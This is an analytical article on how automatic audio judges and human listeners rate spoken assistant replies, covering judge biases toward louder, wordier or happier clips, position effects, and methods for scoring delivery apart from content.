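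The case for using automatic judges is reasonable. *AudioJudge* describes a ranking of 13 spoken assistants in which Gemini 2.5 Flash made three separate judgments of each pair of replies, on the words, on tone and prosody, and on technical quality. The ranking from its majority verdicts correlated at 0.91 with people's. Accuracy on single pairs depended on the task. GPT-4o-Audio picked the more natural of two English clips 70.5% of the time, about as often as two new annotators did (71%). It identified the faster of two clips 47% of the time, compared with 78% for the annotators.

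### One score or a comparison

A judge can score each clip separately or compare two clips and pick one. Single scores are convenient for training, because a model's output needs a score even when there is nothing to compare it with. Comparisons are more accurate, at least for general-purpose models. On three collections of English, Mandarin and Thai speech, GPT-4o-Audio picked the clip that people had rated higher 66% to 71% of the time when it compared the two. When it scored each clip from 1 to 5 and the higher score won, it agreed with people only 47% to 53% of the time. Worked examples raised the best single-score result to 59%.

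An audit by Huo and colleagues shows that the two methods also differ in how clearly they reveal a bias. The researchers tested six judges by changing one property of a clip at a time. Two came from the SpeechJudge project, whose annotators had compared clips for naturalness. SpeechJudge-BTRM returns only a score, while SpeechJudge-GRM compares two clips and writes out its reasons. UniSRM and SQ-LLM are also specialised judges, but they assess speech quality more broadly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are general-purpose models that followed written instructions. All except SpeechJudge-BTRM can compare clips.

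### Louder, wordier and livelier clips

For the loudness test, four TTS systems read 80 sentences, and the researchers made quieter and louder copies of each recording. For the wording test, they used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one from Wikipedia and one a simplified version, and had the same synthetic voice read both. For example, one simplified sentence was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide", and the original began "The name Perth has hence been used for a number of other". For the emotion test, they took recordings of ten people who each acted the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, and set them all to the same loudness.

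Fifteen listeners with native or near-native English then judged 60 pairs of these kinds. Their answers help to separate a judge's own bias from a preference that people share. The table gives the share of comparisons that the altered clip won, with ties counted as half a win, so 0.5 means no preference:

| Altered clip and its rival | Mean of five judges | Lowest and highest judge | Listeners (95% confidence interval) |
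|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder, against the original level | 0.578 | 0.541 and 0.616 | 0.612 (0.548 to 0.671) |
| Wordier, against simplified | 0.707 | 0.570 and 0.846 | 0.547 (0.464 to 0.627) |
| Happy, against neutral | 0.531 | 0.470 and 0.598 | 0.407 (0.326 to 0.488) |
| Sad, against neutral | 0.403 | 0.328 and 0.555 | 0.217 (0.129 to 0.320) |

The judges' preference for louder speech is no stronger than the listeners'. Every judge that compared clips favoured a 6-decibel increase in volume, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably favoured a 3-decibel increase. The original clips were 7 decibels quieter than the emotional recordings, so listeners may have found the louder copies easier to hear. That would justify some of their preference, although the speech itself was no better.

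The judges differed most from the listeners on wording. Listeners had almost no preference, while all five judges favoured the wordier clip. Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preference. A simplified clip padded with silence to the length of the wordier one won only 0.41 of comparisons against the unpadded version, and a clip that repeated the simplified sentence won 0.46. The wordier clip still won 0.70 against a padded clip of the same length. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely changed its preference (0.701 without the instruction and 0.695 with it).

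This result resembles a halo effect in reverse, with richer wording raising a judge's opinion of the speech. Alternatively, more complex sentences may give a synthetic voice more room to vary its melody, so the judges may have been responding partly to delivery.

The judges disagreed about happy speech. UniSRM, SQ-LLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro reliably favoured the happy clips, while SpeechJudge-GRM and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no reliable preference. Listeners leaned towards the neutral clips, but the evidence is borderline because the confidence interval lies just below 0.5 and a separate significance test found no reliable difference. Listeners and four of the five judges disliked sad speech, while UniSRM slightly favoured it. Two judges also marked angry speech down, but the listeners heard no angry clips.

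These results are weak evidence of which spoken reply people would find more helpful. The listeners heard single sentences with acted emotions and no surrounding conversation, and were asked which clip had "better overall naturalness and speech quality". A cheerful reading of "One two three, where is your breakfast" may sound forced, so a listener asked about naturalness could reasonably mark it down. The same listener might welcome a cheerful tone in a reply to good news.

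The listener samples were also small, with 12 to 18 pairs behind each result, compared with 80 to 200 for the judges. The gap on wording is wide enough to take seriously for four of the judges, but SpeechJudge-GRM's 0.570 is well within the listeners' confidence interval.

### What single scores hid

SQ-LLM gave the louder clips and the originals identical scores, yet the louder clips won 59.1% of its comparisons. No judge consistently gave the wordier clips higher single scores. The mismatch between single scores and comparisons was starkest when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip. UniSRM gave 86% of the padded clips the same score as the originals, but the padded clips won only 7% of its comparisons.

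Single scores show less bias than comparisons partly because a scale of five whole numbers can't register a small difference, while even a small difference can decide a comparison. A developer who checks a judge's single scores for bias could therefore find none and then train on its comparisons, where the bias shows. Emotion was an exception, since four of the five judges that gave single scores changed them with the speaker's emotion. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored happy clips a quarter of a standard deviation higher than neutral ones.

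### Judges that choose by position

Listeners lean slightly towards the reply they hear second, but for some automatic judges, position almost determines the choice. In the wording test, SpeechJudge-GRM chose the second clip in 91.6% of the comparisons where it picked a winner.

Huo and colleagues played every pair to the judges in both orders and averaged the results. This keeps position bias from being mistaken for a preference for one of the clips, but it also pulls the averages towards 0.5. A judge that always picks the first clip, for example, will average 0.5. For emotional speech, swapping the order changed UniSRM's preference by 0.80 on average. If that gap applied equally to every emotion, UniSRM's averaged preference could only fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The same calculation gives a minimum averaged preference of about 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for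 SpeechJudge-GRM.

Order decided so many verdicts for four of the five judges that they could hardly have matched the listeners' 0.217 for sad speech, even if they had rejected it in every other case. Their weaker bias against sad speech may therefore be largely an effect of position. SQ-LLM, which was much less sensitive to order (a gap of 0.10), gave sad clips the lowest rate, 0.328. UniSRM's 0.598 for happy speech is close to the maximum its sensitivity to order allowed, which suggests that it nearly always chose the happy clip when order didn't decide.

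Newer judges still have this problem. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, joined two clips into one recording, separated by a tone, and played the clips in both orders. One task was to pick the clean clip over a very noisy one. Another was to pick the more natural of two clips that people had rated at least a point apart. A judge that follows the sound should pick the same clip both times, so it should rarely pick the same position:

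| Judge | Same position twice, clean or noisy | Correct | Same position twice, naturalness | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 98% | 42% | 69% |
| GPT-Audio | 97% | 51% | 76% | 52% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% | 50% | 87% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The last three judges were right about half the time because they usually chose the same position, which held the better clip in half of the trials. They failed the first task even though the noise was as loud as the speech and should have been easy to hear. But a judge that fails one task can pass another, as Audio Flamingo 3 did when it distinguished angry from neutral speech 95% of the time. Giving GPT-Audio the clips as separate files made it rely less on position but did not make it more accurate.

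In *AudioJudge*, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their verdicts on the content of spoken replies less often, in roughly one pair in eight to ten, although their instructions already warned them against position bias. The instructions also told them to ignore length, but every judge tested still chose the longer reply more often when people had rated the two equally good. Those people had read the replies, and listeners give length less weight than readers do, so a judge with this bias may be even further from listeners' preferences.

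*AudioJudge* reports that length bias did little harm to its rankings, because it mainly affected close pairs and did not favour any particular system. That argument holds for a leaderboard, where errors can cancel out across many comparisons, but it is weaker for training, where each judgment becomes an example. A speech model trained on these judgments could learn to favour longer replies.

### Written reasons that leave out the cause

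Judges that explain their verdicts seem easier to check, since a developer could look for cases in which loudness or a cheerful tone decided the result. Huo and colleagues searched the written reasons for words that named what they had changed. They checked loudness only in UniSRM's reasons, none of which contained "loud", "loudness" or "volume". Less than 1% contained terms such as "level" or "decibels". Every explanation mentioned prosody, naturalness or quality.

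The judges' reasons were little better on the other changes. The three judges whose reasons the researchers checked for wording mentioned length at most 3% of the time, and judges rarely named the emotion of a clip. They did best on repeated sentences, which they mentioned in 6% to 28% of cases, but judges that mentioned the repetition did not reliably mark the clip down for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the repeated clip about as often when it mentioned the repetition (11.8%) as when it didn't (13.9%).

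In one comparison, SpeechJudge-GRM scored two recordings of the same person reading the breakfast sentence, giving the neutral reading a 9 and the sad one a 2. Its explanation correctly described the sad clip as slower and flatter, with more pauses, but counted these as faults and called the speech "robotic", even though the speaker was human. The explanation matched the scores, so checking that the two were consistent would not have revealed a problem.

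A keyword search can miss a cue when the judge uses a broader word for it, such as "prosody", and a cue missing from the reasons may still have had an effect inside the model. But a developer can see only the written reasons, and would rarely learn from them that a reply won because it was louder or more cheerful.

### Whether judges can detect delivery at all

A judge can't share a taste for lively speech if it can't tell lively speech from flat. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, tested this with 5,175 pairs of recordings. Each pair came with a target, such as whispering, speaking quickly or stressing a certain word, and the judge had to say which clip met it better or declare a tie. Six people answered a sample of 50 questions for each attribute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including for SpeechJudge-7B, a judge fine-tuned for naturalness:

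| Attribute | Listeners | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio | SpeechJudge-7B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 85.7 | 48.5 | 36.4 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Speaking rate | 91.0 | 88.9 | 77.6 | 48.0 | 50 |
| Emphasis | 85.7 | 49.7 | 43.8 | 32.9 | 33.3 |

GPT-4o Audio did much better on speaking rate here than in *AudioJudge*, probably in part because the two clips always contained the same words, which makes a difference in speed easier to detect.

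The low scores for style and emphasis come mostly from ties. When one clip was better, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 79% of the time for style and 82% for emphasis, compared with 86% and 95% for listeners. When neither was better, it declared a tie only 18% and 19% of the time, while listeners did so 85% and 76% of the time. A judge like this can often identify the better clip, but it will also report a preference between two voices that suit a reply equally well, and training on its ratings will reinforce that preference.

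Gemini 2.5 Flash judged style correctly 84% of the time when both clips had the same words, but 37% when the words differed. Listeners scored about 86% either way. This is a serious weakness for judging assistants, because two answers to the same request almost always differ in wording. Text can override sound even more directly. When Park and colleagues gave six judges a recording with a written description that named the wrong emotion, five identified the right emotion no more than 10% of the time. But four of the six almost always ignored a wrong label for the language being spoken, which they could identify by ear.

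A good judge also has to decide whether a tone suits the person being answered. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, recorded the same user request in two emotions, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge heard one version of the request and chose between the two replies. With a plain instruction, all 11 judges scored between 49% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 65% when told to attend to the user's emotion. It paired 91% correctly when given both versions of the request and both replies.

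Gemini 3 Pro could therefore tell the two emotions apart, but it made little use of the difference when it heard only one request, as a judge normally would. The five people who tried the task scored from 62% to 100%, so some items were hard. Still, a judge whose choice barely depends on the user's tone can't reliably reward warmth for a distressed caller and a brisker manner for someone in a hurry.

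### Which biases the judges share with listeners

Automatic judges largely share listeners' preference for louder clips and dislike of sad ones. As with a reward model, checking the judge against people won't expose a bias they share, so the remedy has to come from defining what should count as quality. If loudness is irrelevant to quality, every clip should have the same loudness before the judge rates it.

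Listeners mostly do not share the judges' preference for wordier speech, heavy reliance on position or reluctance to declare ties, so playing the same pairs to people can expose these biases. The same is true of the preference for happy speech that three of the judges had, although the listeners' answers might change if the happy voices sounded sincere or suited the reply.

None of these studies tested whether a judge would choose a wrong answer in a warm voice over a right answer in a plain one. Three judges favoured happy speech when the words were identical, so a warm voice could decide a close comparison. But judges also struggled to assess style when the words differed, which suggests that wording would often matter more than warmth. In the oven example, a judge might mostly ignore the smile and still choose the reply with the wrong temperature if it gave a longer explanation.

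## When should delivery count, and how can it be scored apart from content?

Listeners and automatic judges both favour louder clips, so comparing their ratings can't show whether loudness should raise a clip's score. Someone has to decide how delivery should count. At least three answers are reasonable, and they conflict most when a cheerful voice gives wrong information, such as an incorrect oven temperature.

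### Three views of what delivery deserves

On the listener-choice view, delivery is part of a spoken reply and listeners may reward whatever they like. Someone who talks to an assistant every day has a good reason to avoid a voice that grates, and knows at least as well as any researcher which voice that is. Tastes also differ widely, so any official standard of pleasantness would be wrong for many people. But a vote can rest on a mistake. A listener who chose "190 degrees" because the speaker sounded knowledgeable would probably change the vote on learning that the answer was 177, while one who knew the answer and liked the smiling voice might not. The view is most convincing for preferences that people keep once they know the facts. Researchers can check this by revealing the right answer and asking again.

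The fit view is that delivery deserves credit only when it suits the speaker and the situation. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) test voice assistants for this in *ParaS2S*. They wrote neutrally worded sentences and had each one spoken in two ways that call for different replies. For example, when someone says the city is planning a new mall near their house, a good assistant should express pleasure too if they sound happy, but ask what they are worried about if they sound angry. They left out questions such as who the US president is, because the reply should be the same whatever the tone.

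Three experts scored replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user. When four TTS systems read the same suitable reply aloud, average scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.47, with the flatter voices lowest. Three complete voice assistants, which often missed the user's mood, averaged only 2.7 to 2.9. The choice of voice therefore changed the score by about half a point, while assistants that tended to say the wrong thing for the mood scored at least a full point below the lowest-scoring voice. An AI judge that was given the user's tone but only the text of the reply matched the experts fairly well (a correlation of 0.76). Adding a description of how the reply sounded raised the correlation only to 0.78. That description came from another AI model and may have been crude, but much of the experts' scoring seems to have depended on the words.

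The main objection to the fit view is that someone has to decide what fits. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a man and a woman ask for help choosing gym clothes, and the suggested replies recommend tank tops to him and sports bras and leggings to her. Many users would be happy with that, but others would resent an assistant that guessed their sex from their voice. The example of a child asking how to buy stocks is easier to defend, since a child usually needs an adult to open the account.

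The trust view is that delivery misleads when it raises trust without raising accuracy. The Mandarin study is the strongest evidence for this view, since an authoritative voice made people much more likely to choose false claims. But every claim in that task was false, so persuasion could only do harm. Suppose listeners accept 70 of every 100 claims from an assistant, and a more assured voice raises this to 80. If listeners can't tell the assistant's true claims from its false ones, an average of 9.5 of the ten extra claims they accept will be true when the assistant is right 95% of the time, but only six when it is right 60% of the time. The same voice can therefore help or harm listeners, depending on how accurate the assistant is.

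### A consoling reply, a medical fact and a wrong answer

The views are easier to compare on particular replies.

| Reply | Listener-choice view | Fit view | Trust view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consoling someone whose dog has died | Credit the voice that listeners prefer | Credit a gentle voice and mark down a bright one | Little objection, since the reply makes no factual claim |
| Giving the maximum daily dose of paracetamol | Credit the voice that listeners prefer | Credit clear, steady speech | Credit speech that helps people hear the figure, but not an air of authority |
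| Giving the wrong oven temperature cheerfully | Credit the smile if listeners would still choose it knowing the error | Cheerfulness suits a kitchen, so the delivery passes | Mark the delivery down for making an error easier to believe |

Consoling replies are the strongest case for counting delivery. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) made a synthetic voice read "My beloved dog passed away quietly in his sleep tonight" in a euphoric tone. Accurate words did not make that a good reading. A reply to the bereaved owner also needs a fitting tone, and a transcript would miss most of the problem if the tone were wrong. A supporter of the trust view could still object that a tender voice suggests the speaker cares, when the speaker is a machine. That is a fair worry about people who use an assistant for company, but a flat voice would be an odd way to address it.

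The medical figure (4 grams in 24 hours for a healthy adult) has to stay the same whoever asks. Yang and colleagues' rule about factual questions is right about the words but too strict about the voice, because someone who asks in a panic after swallowing too many tablets needs slower, calmer speech than someone filling in a quiz. Warmth could even make the answer less convincing, since the friendly voice in the Mandarin study made people less inclined to believe a claim.

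Scoring delivery only on how well it suits the situation can still reward a wrong answer. A cheerful voice suits a kitchen, so a reply that cheerfully gives the wrong oven temperature would score well on delivery, and averaging that score with content could let it win. Judging accuracy first avoids this, as Ji and colleagues did by giving the lowest score to wrong words in any tone. Delivery can then earn credit for suiting the situation, and listeners' taste can decide between replies that are both correct and suitable.

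Strictly ranking correctness above delivery can give bad results, because few answers are simply right or wrong. Most recipes convert 350 degrees Fahrenheit to 180 Celsius, which is about 3 degrees off but fine for baking. A strict rule would reject a clear, friendly "180" in favour of a mumbled "177". Whoever writes the rule has to say how large an error must be to matter, and that threshold is different for a baking temperature and a drug dose.

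### One clip or four weeks

All three views assume that a listener's reaction to a clip helps predict how well the voice will serve them later. A longer trial gives reason for caution. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 paper by Fang, Liu and colleagues, reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks and exchanged over 300,000 messages with it in total. The researchers randomly gave each person a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice or one with a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations on any topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

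The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. At low levels of use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. This advantage shrank as daily use rose, especially for the neutral voice. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people.

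The neutral voice lost more of its advantage among heavy users, so the trial doesn't support the simple explanation that an engaging voice hooks people and harms them. The trial also can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because the researchers randomised the voice but not the amount of use, and lonely people may well talk to a chatbot more. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether any version was better than none. The two voice chatbots also had different instructions, so the engaging one may have differed in wording as well as tone.

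The trial shows that the apparent benefit of a voice can change with the amount of use, which a vote on a ten-second clip can't measure. It leaves open whether people do better with the voice they would have voted for, because nobody in it chose between two clips. To test that, researchers could have people choose between two voices, give each person one of them at random for a month, and check whether those who got their favourite were better off. One listener in the *EmojiVoice* study tired of the pleasant voice within a single fairy tale, so some preferences may not last a month.

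### Asking listeners separate questions

The simplest way to score content and delivery apart is to ask about them separately, as Chen and colleagues did with their questions on helpfulness, naturalness and overall preference. They told annotators to ignore a pleasant voice when judging helpfulness, and not to mark a voice down on naturalness merely for sounding synthetic. They describe 40 test items, but the published percentages are consistent only with 80, with 51 wins, 13 ties and 16 losses for the new model on helpfulness.

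Scoring delivery apart from content works only if people can separate the two when asked, and a well-known experiment gives reason for doubt. In Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *The Halo Effect* (1977), 118 students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one film and cold and distant in the other, but his face and accent were the same in both. Students who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating.

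The students who saw the cold instructor also got cause and effect backwards. They said their dislike of him had not affected how they rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and thought these had made them like him less. If listeners make the same mistake, telling them to ignore the voice won't help much, because a listener who has rated an answer higher for its warm delivery will believe that the answer itself was better. However, the experiment didn't test such an instruction. The students also saw the instructor rather than only hearing him, and they rated features of a person, whereas listeners can check whether a number in a reply is wrong.

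Asking about each quality separately works for some qualities. Bamgbose and colleagues had three professional linguists mark 860 clips of synthetic speech pass or fail on ten points. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 for wrong sounds and 0.82 for stress on the wrong syllable, but lower for whether the emotion suited the words (0.60) and whether the delivery was too flat or too lively (0.46). Ordinary listeners would probably agree less, because these were trained raters judging errors that the researchers had mostly put in on purpose. The qualities closest to warmth and expressiveness are among the hardest to rate consistently, even when each has its own question.

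Automatic judges had more trouble with separate questions than the linguists did. When Bamgbose and colleagues asked four AI models to score every point, two of them gave nearly all clips the same score. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on emotional fit, where its scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the linguists' when it judged that point alone and could read the words. Its correlation on expressiveness was about zero.

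If raters judge content and delivery separately, their answers should sometimes favor different replies. Published totals like those of Chen and colleagues don't show whether this happened, because two questions can have similar overall win rates but different winners on many items. Researchers could report how often the winners differ. They could also give each question to different people so that no rater can match one answer to the other, but the voice can still influence the accuracy rating.

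### Telling a judge what to ignore

Instructions can also list cues that judges should ignore. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to compare voice assistants on over 1,000 spoken requests in *SpeechParaling-Bench*. They instructed Gemini to ignore the speaker's gender and voice characteristics, score each quality independently, and give no extra credit for exaggerated expressiveness unless it is relevant to the quality being tested.

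The exception at the end makes this more useful than a ban on expressiveness. In one example, a user says indifferently that they hadn't noticed what they ate in the cafeteria. One assistant accepts this calmly and adds that sometimes people just need to eat. Another chats about whether the food was bland or spicy. Gemini chose the calm reply because it suited a user who didn't want to talk. An instruction to reward lively speech would probably have favoured the chatty one.

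The same prompt also instructs Gemini to predict human preference, which can conflict with its other instructions. If people prefer a reply partly for its voice, Gemini can't both predict their choice and ignore the voice. Liu and colleagues compared Gemini's results with human judgements on 416 pairs, and the two rankings of assistants correlated at 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English. With only five assistants, a correlation of 0.90 means that two adjacent assistants swapped places. The human judges also worked from similar instructions, so the agreement can't show whether the warning about exaggeration had any effect.

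A developer can test the warning by running the same pairs with and without it. When Huo and colleagues did this for length, the instruction barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for wordier clips. Other instructions may work, but a developer should measure their effect before relying on them.

### Reporting the scores separately

Even good separate scores lose their value if a developer adds them up. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) had people rate 15 voice assistants in difficult conversations, such as calls from hostile or frightened customers. Their *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, published by the voice-AI company Hume AI, reports the naturalness of the voice separately from how the assistant handled the caller.

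The rankings differed by measure. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 was among the top five on all four measures of how it dealt with callers but not on naturalness. A system that combined Deepgram's speech software with GPT-4o Mini had the most natural voice (4.27 out of 5), while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was best at steering a hostile caller back to the problem. A single average would have hidden these differences from a company that needed one quality more than the other.

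Reporting the two scores separately doesn't guarantee that listeners judged them separately. The naturalness ratings came from the same recordings as the behaviour ratings, so handling a caller's problem well could make the voice seem better, and a better voice could make the handling seem better. The differences between neighbouring systems were also small, and the published standard deviations describe variation between tests, not the uncertainty of each score. If the report gives no weights for combining the scores, each buyer choosing a system applies their own, and a buyer who has just heard a charming demonstration may not apply them carefully.

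Delivery and content should also be separated in training, because a model learns from a combined score. Chen and colleagues compared applying preference training to all of a speech model's output with applying it only to the words. In both cases, the model also learned from example recordings. With equal weight on the two kinds of training, limiting preference training to the words raised the average score on reasoning tests from 48.7 to 52.6, and expressiveness from 2.48 to 2.60 out of 5. But the reward was still a single score for the whole spoken reply, so if good delivery raised that score, the training would have credited the words.

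### Changing the clips themselves

Researchers can also remove a cue before anyone hears it. Loudness is the easiest to remove, since software can equalise the level of every clip in seconds. But some loudness belongs to the delivery. Smiling made speech louder in the Dutch conversations, so equalising the level removes part of the smile. A whispered reply at a child's bedside would come out as loud as a weather forecast. Matching the average level also leaves pitch, pace and emphasis unchanged, so raters can still use those as shortcuts.

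Using several voices for each system makes it less likely that a system wins because of a lucky choice of voice. In the customer-service study, the choice of voice would account for about a third of the variation in preference with one voice per system, and about 6% with eight, the number Girard and colleagues used. Ayllon and colleagues collected over 785,000 ratings of 31 text-to-speech configurations but mostly used each provider's default voice, so their rankings reflect those voices at least as much as the systems. More ratings can't fix that, because every extra listener hears the same voice.

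The default voice may still be the right one to test if customers will hear it. Averaging over several voices also doesn't correct for warmth when all of one system's voices are warmer than its rival's.

The strictest way to keep delivery out of a content score is to hide the audio. In a second study, Chen and colleagues used two speech models to generate up to eight spoken replies to each of 40 prompts. Raters scored content from the transcript alone. They scored delivery from the audio alone and were told to ignore whether the answer was correct.

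A transcript score is a good check on accuracy but a poor replacement for asking listeners whether a spoken answer was useful. Transcripts leave out sarcasm and mumbling, and Broukhim and colleagues found that readers are more generous than listeners to long replies. A reply that readers prefer may be too long to follow by ear.

This study's results also bear on how quickly training might favour delivery over content. In the worked example of a reward, warmth rose faster than content because the model's replies varied more in warmth. The replies of the two models in this study varied more in content. Between replies to the same prompt, the variance in content scores was 1.07 for one model and 0.91 for the other, compared with 0.39 and 0.51 for delivery. If listeners weighted content at 1.0 and delivery at 0.8, as in that example, training would improve content two to three times as fast as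 delivery. The delivery score covered clarity and fluency as well as emotion, so warmth alone might vary differently, and a model that could speak in many styles would vary more in delivery.

Here too, automatic scores matched human ratings better on content than on delivery. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied the training reward, ranked replies to the same prompt in an order that agreed only loosely with people's on content (average correlations of 0.50 and 0.58) and barely on delivery (0.15 and 0.29). A developer who scores the two separately may find that the delivery score is mostly noise.

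### The crossed experiment

None of these remedies measures how much delivery counts relative to content. To measure that, researchers need answers that differ in quality, each spoken in more than one way. In a crossed experiment, they take a better and a worse answer to each question and record each one warmly and plainly. The oven question gives four clips: "177" warm, "177" plain, "190" warm and "190" plain.

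The four clips make six pairs. The table shows what to expect if the better answer is worth 0.5 on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model and a warm voice is worth 0.8, the invented figures from the earlier example:

| Pair | What differs | Log-odds | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 warm, 190 warm | The answer | 0.5 | 62% choose 177 |
| 177 plain, 190 plain | The answer | 0.5 | 62% choose 177 |
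| 177 warm, 177 plain | The voice | 0.8 | 69% choose warm |
| 190 warm, 190 plain | The voice | 0.8 | 69% choose warm |
| 177 warm, 190 plain | Both, in favour of 177 | 1.3 | 79% choose 177 |
| 177 plain, 190 warm | Both, in opposite directions | −0.3 | 43% choose 177 |

Most comparisons of whole products involve differences in both content and delivery, like the last two rows, so they can't be used on their own to estimate the weights. A result of 43% fits a content weight of 0.5 and a delivery weight of 0.8, but it fits 0.1 and 0.4 equally well. Pairs that differ only in content or only in delivery show which weights are right.

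The design can also show that a single pair of weights is too simple. If warmth makes listeners less alert to errors, 177 will beat 190 less often when both voices are warm than when both are plain. If listeners notice the error and find cheerfulness out of place, the warm voice will beat the plain one less often when both say 190 than when both say 177. If the first five rows fit the model but the last one doesn't, listeners weigh content and delivery differently when the two conflict, which is the case that matters most for training.

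For the results to mean anything, the same speaker should record both versions of a reply, so that a preference for a speaker isn't mistaken for a preference for a tone. Using several speakers also guards against this. Other listeners should confirm that the warm clip sounds warmer and that the plain one sounds plain rather than bored. Each pair should be played in both orders at matched loudness. The replies should include errors that listeners can catch and errors that they can't, because listeners who know the right answer may be hard to fool, while those who don't can only go by the voice.

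Researchers should also ask one group of listeners which answer is more accurate and another group which reply they prefer overall. Warmth should not affect judgments of accuracy, so any influence it has there is bias as this reference defines it. Some influence on overall preference may be appropriate.

If about 69% choose the warm voice, roughly 450 independent votes would be enough to estimate the delivery value to within 0.2 either way, with 95% confidence. A real study would need more, because repeated votes from one person, or on one question, are not fully independent. It would also need many questions, because a warm voice may matter more for advice than for arithmetic.

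### Subtracting the voice

Once researchers know the delivery weight, they can correct votes on pairs where delivery and content both vary. They take the log-odds that listeners' choices imply and remove the part due to delivery:

corrected log-odds = observed log-odds − delivery weight × delivery gap

In the uncorrected example, the better reply was 1 unit less warm and won 43% of votes, or log-odds of about −0.3. With a delivery weight of 0.8, the corrected log-odds are −0.3 − 0.8 × (−1) = 0.5. The better reply would win 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 62% of votes if both replies had the same voice.

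Uncertainty about the weight carries over to the corrected rate, which could be anywhere from 57% to 67% if the true weight is between 0.6 and 1.0. The weight also has to come from the same kind of vote as the one being corrected. Majority decisions by panels of nine turned the gap of −0.3 into −0.74, and subtracting a weight estimated from individual listeners would leave only 0.06, or about 51%, so the better answer would look barely better than the worse one. The warmth of each clip has to be measured too. If the people who rate warmth also judge the answers, their opinion of an answer may affect their warmth score, and the correction would then remove some of the effect of content along with the effect of the voice. The crossed experiment avoids this because the researchers decide in advance which clip is warm.

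A developer who only wants to rank answers can skip the weight and choose the voice for each reply at random. In the example, the better answer would have the warmer voice in a quarter of pairs and the plainer voice in another quarter, and the voices would match in the rest. It would win about 61% of votes, close to the 62% for matching voices. Individual votes would still contain the bias, but on average it would not favour either answer.

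Both methods treat every effect of the voice as an error, but for some replies delivery is part of the quality. Suppose two assistants say the same kind words to the person whose dog has died, one gently and the other briskly, and the gentle voice again has a log-odds advantage of 0.8, so it wins 69% of votes. The correction subtracts 0.8 and scores the two replies as equal at 50%, even though the listeners were right to prefer the gentle one.

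A researcher could subtract only the undeserved part of the voice's effect. If 0.5 of the 0.8 were proper credit for a voice that suited the reply, the correction would remove 0.3, and the gentle reply would keep a win rate of 62%. But researchers can't determine that split from the votes. The crossed experiment can measure how much a voice sways people, but how much it should sway them depends on the kind of reply. It should not sway them at all when they are judging the accuracy of an oven temperature.
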